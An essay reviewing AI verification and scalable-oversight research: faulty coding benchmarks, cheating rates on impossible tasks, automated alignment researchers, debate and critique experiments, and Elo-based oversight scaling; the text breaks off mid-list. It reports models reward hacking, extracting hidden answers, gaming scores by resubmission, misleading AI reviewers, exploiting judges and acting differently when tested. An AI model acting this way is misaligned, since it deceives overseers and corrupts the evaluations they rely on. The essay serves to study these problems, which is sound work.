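Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If he is right, AI systems will improve fastest where people can check their work automatically, but many of the most important decisions can't be checked that way.

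Suppose an AI system proposes a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals and claims that it is good for people. To prove this in Lean, someone would have to define "good for people". They could define it as a fall in average waiting times and deaths, and the system might prove that its plan achieves both. But the plan could do this by closing rural clinics, so that fewer people join a waiting list. Adding a condition about clinics would rule out that plan, but not other harmful plans that whoever wrote the definition hadn't thought of.

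Mathematicians don't have this difficulty with the zeta function, because its definition fully determines what it is. But people have ideas about what is good for them before anyone writes a definition, and the definition can fail to match those ideas. People also disagree about what is good, so even a perfect record of one person's values would be the wrong specification for someone else.

The proof would also need a formal model of the country, including how patients, doctors and future governments will behave. Lean could establish that the plan works in the model, but whether the model resembles the country is a question for evidence and judgement. The same is true of much alignment research. A proof that an AI model will not deceive its users, for example, would need an exact definition of deception that applies to the numbers inside a neural network and a complete description of the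 situations the AI model will meet, and nobody has either.

Some parts of a plan can still be stated exactly. A proof could show that the hospital budget never exceeds a limit, or that the new schedule always leaves a surgeon on call if staff turn up as planned. Each such proof gives people one less thing to check and more time for the rest. An assistant could also test a proposed definition of "good for people" by looking for terrible plans that satisfy it, although finding none wouldn't prove that none exist.

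## Program tests and experiments as a substitute for human judgement

Nobody can prove that a hospital plan is good, but a country could try it in one region and count the deaths. An engineer could cut the power to a test machine to see what happens instead of writing a formal specification. Tests usually take less work than a proof, and people can read the results without following the reasoning behind the plan. But tests establish less because they cover only the cases somebody runs.

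Suppose the database change loses a payment in one of every 1,000 power cuts, at random. The chance that $n$ simulated power cuts all go well is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^n,$$

which is 37% for 1,000 cuts and 5% for 3,000. So the engineer needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at all. Even this assumes that her tests resemble real use. If she cuts the power only while the database is idle, a million runs will tell her nothing about a cut during a write.

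A test also reflects somebody's idea of success, which may be incomplete or wrong. It can be strict enough to reject good work or loose enough to accept bad work.

### Faulty tests in two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix a described problem in a real open-source project. Each fix passes or fails based on hidden tests taken from the project's history. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138.

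In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests looked for a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so any fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One description covered a single issue, but the original developers had fixed three, and the tests checked all three.

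The 59.4% is a share of the problems OpenAI picked because a model often failed them, not of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved everything else and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Faulty tests may therefore explain much of the recent slowdown in scores. These tests remained in the benchmark even though three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove such flaws when OpenAI put it together in 2024.

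OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents examined these by running code and reading the projects, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

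The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have weak tests that accept an incomplete fix. Models may also have found the answers elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

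### What strong models do to weak tests

A model can pass a test without doing the task if it finds the expected answer, remembers it from training or exploits a bug in the scoring. On one SWE-bench Verified problem, the tests required an option that the description didn't name. GPT-5.2 recalled the option from the project's release notes. OpenAI identified 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though they were almost impossible to solve from the information given.

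Researchers can measure deliberate cheating with coding tasks that have no honest solution, so that any pass must be a cheat. The rates that Bowkis and colleagues cite for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 aren't comparable, because the first counts such cheating and the second counts false claims to have finished. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model), gives comparable rates for two Anthropic models:

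| Impossible task | Model | No instruction against cheating | With an instruction against cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Telling a model not to cheat usually reduced cheating, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often on the interface tasks when told not to. A model may cheat less when an honest solution exists, so these rates don't show how often it cheats in ordinary work.

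Cheating can make a test result almost impossible to interpret. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored such attempts:

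| How METR scored cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator excludes those four tasks. None of these is clearly right, because the model might have solved some of the four honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. In METR's actual evaluation, excluding the cheating attempts also removed all the data on several long tasks, which had the most bearing on the result.

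METR doesn't regard any of its three estimates as robust. Because the test couldn't settle how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, METR relied on its own judgement of the long-term trend and of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model's abilities weren't far beyond those of other leading models.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR might worry more about a future model that cheated much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A lower cheating rate would be good news only if the detection method were still reliable.

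### What makes an experiment decisive

Cutting the power to a test machine is an unusually good experiment:

- It takes minutes, so the engineer can revise the change and try again the same day.
- It costs little, so she can run it thousands of times.
- Another engineer can repeat it on another machine, which guards against mistakes and lucky results.
- The policy can't easily fake the result if a separate machine, out of its reach, counts the payments.
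- A failure destroys only invented payments.

The result of a test or experiment also has to depend on whether the claim is true. Counting payments shows whether the database keeps them, but not whether its code will be easy to maintain.

A claim about an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, can meet most of these conditions. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. A laboratory can generally test a claim of this kind by making the protein, adding it to the substance it is said to act on and measuring what happens, then repeating the test without the protein for comparison. This is slower than running code, but other laboratories can repeat the experiment without knowing how anyone arrived at the idea.

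The dispute that followed was about credit. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Testing the enzyme can't settle how much Claude contributed, because the reaction would be the same whoever had the idea. Settling that requires a record of what the group shared and what Claude added. Only the laboratory result matters to a patient who might benefit from an enzyme, but someone deciding whether to trust Claude with independent research needs to know who contributed what.

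### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Anthropic has tested how far a score can replace human judgement in alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weak one. The strong model had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The agents could devise any method, and a remote server scored each method by performance gap recovered.

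In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, one of which trained the strong model to write critiques that would help the weak one. Their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But they worked a combined 800 hours, more than two people could work in a week, and were free to invent new methods. The researchers also gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still scored nearly three times as high as the two humans.

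The agents tried to game the score in ways that none of the authors had predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so some uncovered the correct ones by changing a single answer, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. Some tried many random starting points for training and kept the one that happened to score best. In related coding tasks, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the program instead.

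The researchers disqualified the cheating they found. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues had also included harder mathematics and coding questions to check whether methods would carry over, but some of the shortcuts worked on those as well.

Wen and colleagues tried two methods that had done well on chat replies, unchanged, on mathematics and coding. The better method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on coding worse. They also tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was half a point, which could have been noise. They tried only one method there, and they suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough.

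The experiment gives some support to the view that checking is easier than doing. Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and verified them in far less time than they would have needed to devise them. But they expect that agents optimising only for outcomes will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

### From one score to many benchmarks

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents a more practical task, which was to train small models out of ten common failures, such as deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs and revealing private information. Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For a benchmark $b$, on which a perfect score is 1, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

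$$c_b=\frac{\text{new score}_b-\text{original score}_b}{1-\text{original score}_b}.$$

They combined the results for $k$ benchmarks with a geometric mean:

$$\left(c_1\times c_2\times\cdots\times c_k\right)^{1/k}.$$

Scoring methods by their geometric mean across the benchmarks makes it harder to do well by ignoring one of them. A method that achieves 90%, 90% and 10% of the possible improvement has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If it achieves nothing on one benchmark, its combined score is zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

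The best methods achieved from 26% of the possible improvement (for giving in to false beliefs) to 96% (for exploiting flaws in a goal). For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents found a better method than the best human idea for all seven failures, after searching for 6.4 hours on average.

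However, the people submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts per failure. Picking the best of so many attempts also selects for luck. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 150 equally good methods will appear about 5 points better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. They found that starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference, which suggests the agents didn't need human guidance on this kind of problem.

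The improvements carried over better than those in the earlier study. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better on almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI system puts another through difficult conversations. But when agents optimised for just one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, so using several different tests seems to matter.

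A Claude Opus 4.8 monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping to get a better score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved methods before training. The monitor and the agents were the same model, so they could have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say the agents weren't trying hard to hide what they did. The monitor found no cheating in any of the methods the researchers reported as best.

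In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to behave better. Its training achieved 65% of the possible improvement in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This gives some hope that a weaker model could align its successor. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit that produced the final score, and the score covered only ten failures. The early version had also already had some alignment training. The experiment doesn't show whether the version trained by Sonnet 5 would behave as well as the released version in other situations.

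### Better tests still need a judge

AI systems can also help people write tests. An assistant might suggest that the engineer cut the power just after the database confirms a payment and before it writes the payment to disk. This could expose the shortcut in one run, where random cuts might need thousands. She can understand the suggestion without reading all 5,000 lines of the change, and she can reuse the test on every later version. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered AI failure into a realistic test for it. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI says flaws in evaluations have recently become easier to find because models can inspect tests and failed attempts in far more depth.

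Somebody still has to judge whether a test measures the right thing. In that same audit, engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents and the researcher who reviewed their work. People often notice that a test is too strict when a good solution fails it, but a test that is too weak produces a pass, so they may not look at it again unless somebody thinks of a case it should have covered.

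Bowkis and colleagues say the difficulty is greater in alignment research than in research on making models more capable. Developers can measure something close to a model's mathematical ability, but to find out whether it will behave well with real power, they have to use a substitute, such as an honesty test or an experiment on a weaker model, and then judge how informative the result is. Bowkis and colleagues also worry that when AI agents design the measures as well as optimise for them, a hidden flaw in a measure would affect all the later research that relied on it.

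People can sometimes use one measure to check another. In Anthropic's alignment audits, a model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. *Alignment is not solved* describes how researchers used evidence from inside the models to estimate this effect. They also found and removed a training dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. The final model recognised tests less often and misbehaved less, so its better audit scores weren't simply due to better recognition of tests. But somebody first had to suspect that the audits might be misleading. Leike warns that once people no longer understand what models do, improving them will feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

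Moving human judgement from the outputs to the tests can still be worthwhile. An expert who spends a week on a benchmark may save thousands of hours of reading outputs. The benchmark can also be much easier to understand than the work it scores, just as a theorem can be easier to read than its proof. But a mistake in the benchmark affects everything that people select or train with it, not just one output. This is why Anthropic qualifies the August results by noting that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured.

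### Outcomes that are slow, rare or irreversible

A score can guide research only if it arrives soon enough. Chen and colleagues' agents trained each model for about 30 minutes, so they could try many methods in two days. If the hospital plan took five years to affect death rates, 150 attempts one after another would take 750 years. A government could use a faster measure, such as waiting times, but would need years of data to establish that shorter waits lead to fewer deaths.

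AI safety has the same problem when a failure appears only after an agent has worked for several days. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed, and looking for quick measurements that predict slow outcomes. Both would let researchers reserve long experiments for the best ideas. But people can check these predictions only against long experiments that have already finished, and a new kind of AI system might not follow the pattern found in those experiments.

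Testing for rare failures takes far more trials. To be 95% confident that an AI system causes a disaster in fewer than one in a million uses, people would need about three million independent trials without a disaster. The trials would also have to resemble real use, including people's attempts to make the system misbehave.

Some failures are too harmful to risk even once in a real trial. An engineer can safely let a test database lose payments, but a company can't safely give an AI system control of all its servers to see whether it would give them back. If the system kept control, the test would cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

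Developers can simulate such a situation instead, and a system that seizes control in a simulation is clearly cause for concern. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a system that can tell a simulation from the real thing may act differently in each. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment. Before making a decision they can't reverse, people have to judge whether the evidence from safer tests is good enough.

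## Experiments in which weaker judges oversee stronger models

Researchers can study this kind of judgement on a small scale by having a weak judge, either a person or a smaller AI model, oversee a stronger model on questions whose answers the researchers already know. They can then swap in a stronger model or a weaker judge to see how accuracy changes as the capability gap grows.

A judge can be weaker than a model because it lacks information the model has, such as a text, or because it can do less with the same information. Suppose an engineer is judging 5,000 lines of payment code that a model tested with 200 simulated power cuts. If she hasn't seen the test log, she has an information gap, which she can close by reading it. She has an ability gap if she has read the log and all the code but still can't work out why one payment disappeared. A superhuman model creates an ability gap, but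 much of the early evidence is about information gaps.

### Judges who can't see the text

In 2022, Sam Bowman and colleagues studied whether a model could help non-experts approach expert judgement on question-answering tasks, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Researchers call this design *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The design therefore cannot be used with models that outperform human experts.

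Other experiments used an answer key as the ground truth. Researchers chose multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave the passages to the models but not to the judge. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that the teams of Julian Michael (2023), Akbir Khan (2024) and Zachary Kenton (2024) all found judges less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

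Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that Khan and colleagues also found that debates helped weaker judges more when the debaters were optimised for persuasiveness. But the advantage of debate shrank when the judge could read the passage. Elasky and colleagues take this to mean that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

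Kenton and colleagues extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, judging with a debate wasn't consistently more accurate than having the judge answer alone. A debater can supply information the judge lacks by quoting a passage, but quoting can't make up for the judge's lesser ability.

### A critic for code and puzzles

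Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate does help a weaker judge oversee a stronger model. The stronger model proposes an answer and defends it. The same model also acts as a critic and decides whether it agrees with the answer. A weaker model sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decides whether the answer is correct. They compare this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

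The ground truth came from tests for 976 competitive programming problems and from the hidden solutions to 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. Simple accuracy would flatter a judge who approves everything, so the researchers used a measure called *macro-F1*. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", let $P$ be the share of such verdicts that are right and $R$ the share of such answers that the judge identifies. Then

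$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro-F1 is the average of the two results. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge who approves them all has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

The researchers measured the capability gap by how often each model solved the problems alone:

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Solve rates alone | Gain from the critic (points of macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
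| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic had no meaningful advantage at this. The size of the gap doesn't explain these results, because the first two pairs have almost the same gap but the critic helped in only one of them.

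All the stronger models were better at checking answers than at producing them, including in the pairs where debate failed. So for debate to work, the stronger model also has to be better at checking answers than the judge it is helping.

The judges also had to check what the critic told them. In the three successful pairs, the judges worked through the problem themselves in at least 88% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. But gpt-oss-20B did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after a consultancy and only 31% after a debate. It tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it.

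Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judges rejected about as many right answers as before. Elasky and colleagues consider approving wrong answers the more important error to prevent in training. The critic's opening statement provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument rarely changed a verdict. A second consultant used as much computation as a critic but didn't give the same benefit on the coding problems.

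Elasky and colleagues have only five pairs, so they present their explanation as a hypothesis. The two largest gaps are both on puzzles, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a large gap from the effect of the task.

### Two advisers who may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that giving judges less information than the models is a poor substitute for using judges with less ability. They tested weak judges on three sets of expert-level questions with known answers, using cases where two stronger models disagreed and one of them was right. In ordinary debate, where each model had to keep defending its first answer, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers.

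In the alternative, the two models look for the *crux*, the particular premise or step on which they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer. Judging accuracy rose to 62.1%. If $q$ is the judge's chance of picking the right answer when the models still disagree, then approximately

$$\text{accuracy}=P(\text{both end up right})+q\,P(\text{they still disagree}).$$

Suppose both models end up right in half the cases, both end up wrong in a fifth, and they still disagree in the remaining 30%. A judge who guesses when they disagree is right 65% of the time overall. A much better judge, with a $q$ of 70%, is right 71% of the time.

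The method works with a weak judge because it requires little of the judge, but this also means that the judge offers little protection if the models agree on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat either method.

### People who hold the wrong belief

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 non-experts as judges. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement that the researchers had written, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with the wrong general belief.

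After a debate, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate helped people correct mistaken beliefs but left them only slightly more accurate than chance. If a fifth of the judges took part in this experiment, the 57.6% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

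Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. But the reported p-value is 1.0, so the data don't statistically support this claim.

AI judges had less consistent results with the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. The judges could see everything the debaters wrote, but the debaters knew facts that many judges didn't, so the gap between them was partly one of knowledge. The results therefore don't show how well people would judge if they knew the facts but couldn't follow the reasoning.

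### When people add something to a better judge

If an AI system already judges better than people, adding people can make the result worse. People working with CriticGPT, OpenAI's 2024 bug-finding model, didn't beat the model alone on every measure.

Jain and colleagues combined AI and human ratings of sentences written by Gemini in a Google DeepMind study. They used the AI rater's verdict where the AI was confident and the human majority's verdict on the other 280 sentences, which people had judged more accurately than the AI. Measured against careful human raters' labels, this combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

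The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI help for people judging these difficult sentences. Only one clearly improved average accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed people the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, they were correct about 85% of the time if the AI was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided people if the AI was wrong. A one-round debate between two versions of the AI's output made no clear difference.

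When several people judged each sentence with the help of the quotations, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. But practice may explain some of this improvement, because these people could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first. The combined system reached 90.3% in that round without any assistance, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing people the AI's full output, including its confidence, now made them less accurate.

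People can check quotations for themselves, but they may stop checking when they are given a verdict. However, the quotations helped on sentences that people already judged better than the AI did. The study shows how to use the strengths people still have, but its method would help less on a task where they had none. The method also uses the AI's confidence to choose which sentences people judge, so people never see the errors the AI is confident about.

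### Critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who struggle to judge an answer might find it easier to judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. At the first level, a person critiques two answers to a question by comparing them and giving their own answer. At the second, they compare two of these critiques, and at the third, two critiques of critiques.

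The first experiments had no capability gap, because 32 graduates judged each other's work on exam questions. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, people were right 66% of the time when they answered alone, 83% with first-level critique, 91% with second-level and 94% with third-level. Part of this improvement comes from combining more people's work. A majority vote among five separate answers, which takes about as much effort as one second-level critique, was right 82% of the time. Across five kinds of exam question, with 64 questions of each kind, second-level critique beat such a vote by 1.6 points (one question) to 8.8 points.

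Wen and colleagues then had the same people judge two models that outperformed them. The people judged answers and critiques written by two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, on harder mathematics questions and on a reading test for students majoring in English. The exams' answer keys supplied the correct answers.

| Test and model | People alone | AI's own answers | People, first level | People, second level | People, third level |
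|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People with AI critiques were always more accurate than people alone, and in 11 of the 12 cases they were also more accurate than the AI's own answers. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for assisted evaluation when the model is more capable than the judge. But results at the third level of critique were worse than at the second in three of the four settings, so they don't support the idea that critiques keep getting easier to judge with each level.

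The margin by which people beat the AI's answers was also smaller with the larger model, on both tests and at all three levels. At the second level, it fell from 10.2 points to 7.0 in mathematics and from 14.9 to −1.6 in English. The percentages move in steps of about 1.6 points, as they would with 64 questions, so many of these differences amount to only a few questions, though all six are in the same direction.

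The researchers had also removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. Comparing two answers is most useful when only one contains the mistake. It won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, and the researchers had removed the questions where such mistakes were most likely.

AI models gained much less from judging their own critiques. Given one right and one wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B ended up with the right one 55.5% of the time, and Google's Gemma 2 9B 42.3% of the time. When both answers were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time.

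### Separate ratings for overseer and overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the effect of the gap directly. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a model that tries to get past it, called Houdini. Each model gets a separate rating for each role, because it may be better at deceiving than at detecting deception. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the overseen model's is $E_H$,

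$$P(\text{overseer wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

An overseer with an equal rating wins half the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, $g$, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They proposed a curve with three parts:

$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & \text{if } g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & \text{if } g\ge g_2.\end{cases}$$

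A model whose general ability is below $g_1$ is too weak to play the game properly, and one above $g_2$ already plays as well as anyone can. In between, $\alpha$ is how many points of skill the model gains in its role for each point of general ability. Overseers gain ground as both sides improve if their $\alpha$ is higher than that of the models they oversee, and fall behind if it is lower, even when the two sides are equal in general ability. All three parts of the curve appeared in a simple counting game. For the oversight games, Engels and colleagues used only the parts that the data supported.

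In the debate game, the two models being overseen argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the overseer, a judge, reads the transcript and picks one. The game used 20 questions from each of four datasets with known answers. The judge couldn't see any source text, so the gap between the debaters and the judge was partly one of information. The other games were Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames.

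Judges did better when they were more capable, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. One possible reason is that the debater arguing for the truth improves along with its opponent.

Engels and colleagues also modelled oversight in several steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the last model, and let $a$ be the advantage, in rating points, that an overseen model has over an overseer of equal general ability. If both curves have a slope of 1 and the steps are equal, the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is

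$$\left(1+10^{(a+\Delta/n)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. Suppose overseeing is the easier role, with $a=-400$, and the last model is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. One step succeeds 50% of the time, two succeed 58% and three 56%. If the last model is 800 points stronger, one step succeeds only 9% of the time, and the best plan, with four steps, succeeds 33% of the time. If neither role has an advantage, extra steps only lower the chance of success. At 400 points, it falls from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

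Engels and colleagues used their fitted curves and the best number of steps to estimate the chance of success at a gap of 400 points. Their estimates ranged from 9.4% for Wargames to 51.7% for debate. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

These estimates also extend the lines beyond the data, because they are for a gap of 400 points and the 14 models tested span only 274 points on Chatbot Arena. The calculation treats the steps as independent, although a model that evades one overseer would then become the overseer at the next step.

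### Accuracy as the gap widens

The studies measure the gap between judge and model in rating points, solve rates or model size, so their results can't be plotted on one graph. It also matters whether the gap grows because the judge is weaker or because the model is stronger. In Engels and colleagues' debates, accuracy fell with weaker judges but hardly changed with stronger debaters. Human oversight of AI resembles the second case, because people's abilities stay about the same while the models improve.

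Results are mixed when the model being judged improves but the judge does not. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested whether AI judges could detect deception by agents of different sizes. The judges' accuracy dropped substantially as the agents got larger, and smaller judges did worse than larger ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step didn't reliably help, because the agents' false accounts were coherent.

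Accuracy stayed above 90% when the judge only had to extract individual facts and a logic program combined them into a verdict. This worked even with a 7-billion-parameter judge overseeing a 72-billion-parameter agent. Like formal proof, the method requires someone to state what counts as a violation.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments with human judges, a larger model raised second-level accuracy in mathematics and lowered it slightly in English. In both subjects, people added less to what the model could do alone. An assisted evaluator's accuracy can therefore rise with a stronger policy simply because more of the policy's answers are right, even as the evaluator gets worse at catching the wrong ones.

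The best evidence against a steady decline is from Elasky and colleagues, whose critics helped at the two largest gaps. Their explanation also suggests that the benefit of help needn't move in only one direction as the gap grows. A stronger model may widen the critic's advantage over the judge, which makes help more valuable, but it may also write critiques that the judge can't check, which makes the help useless. None of the experiments kept the same people and the same kind of help across more than two levels of policy, so they can't show where one effect overtakes the other.

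All of these experiments needed ground truth, so they used questions that somebody could already answer. Researchers can simulate oversight of a superhuman model by using a weaker judge, but a small model that can't follow a puzzle may not fail in the same way as an expert who can't follow a new kind of argument.

Most of the models were not trained to get past the judges. Engels and colleagues prompted models to be deceptive because they couldn't retrain many of the commercial ones. Elasky and colleagues measured only how well judges labelled existing answers, and warn that better labels don't guarantee a better model after training. A judge that does well on ordinary answers may do much worse on answers from a model trained on its verdicts.

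Carro and colleagues mention a few studies that did train the debaters. In one from 2026, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In another, by Kenton and colleagues, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI model's feedback.

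## What results would show assisted evaluation scaling or stalling

To test whether assisted evaluation keeps pace, researchers would have to hold the judges and method fixed while the policy improved through several levels.

### Three curves and a ceiling

Suppose researchers take five policies of increasing ability and recruit a large pool of engineers. They build an assistant from each policy in the same way, then ask the engineers to accept or reject database changes that the policy wrote. The researchers already know which changes are sound. For each policy, they record three figures:

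- *Unaided accuracy* is how often the engineers are right on their own.
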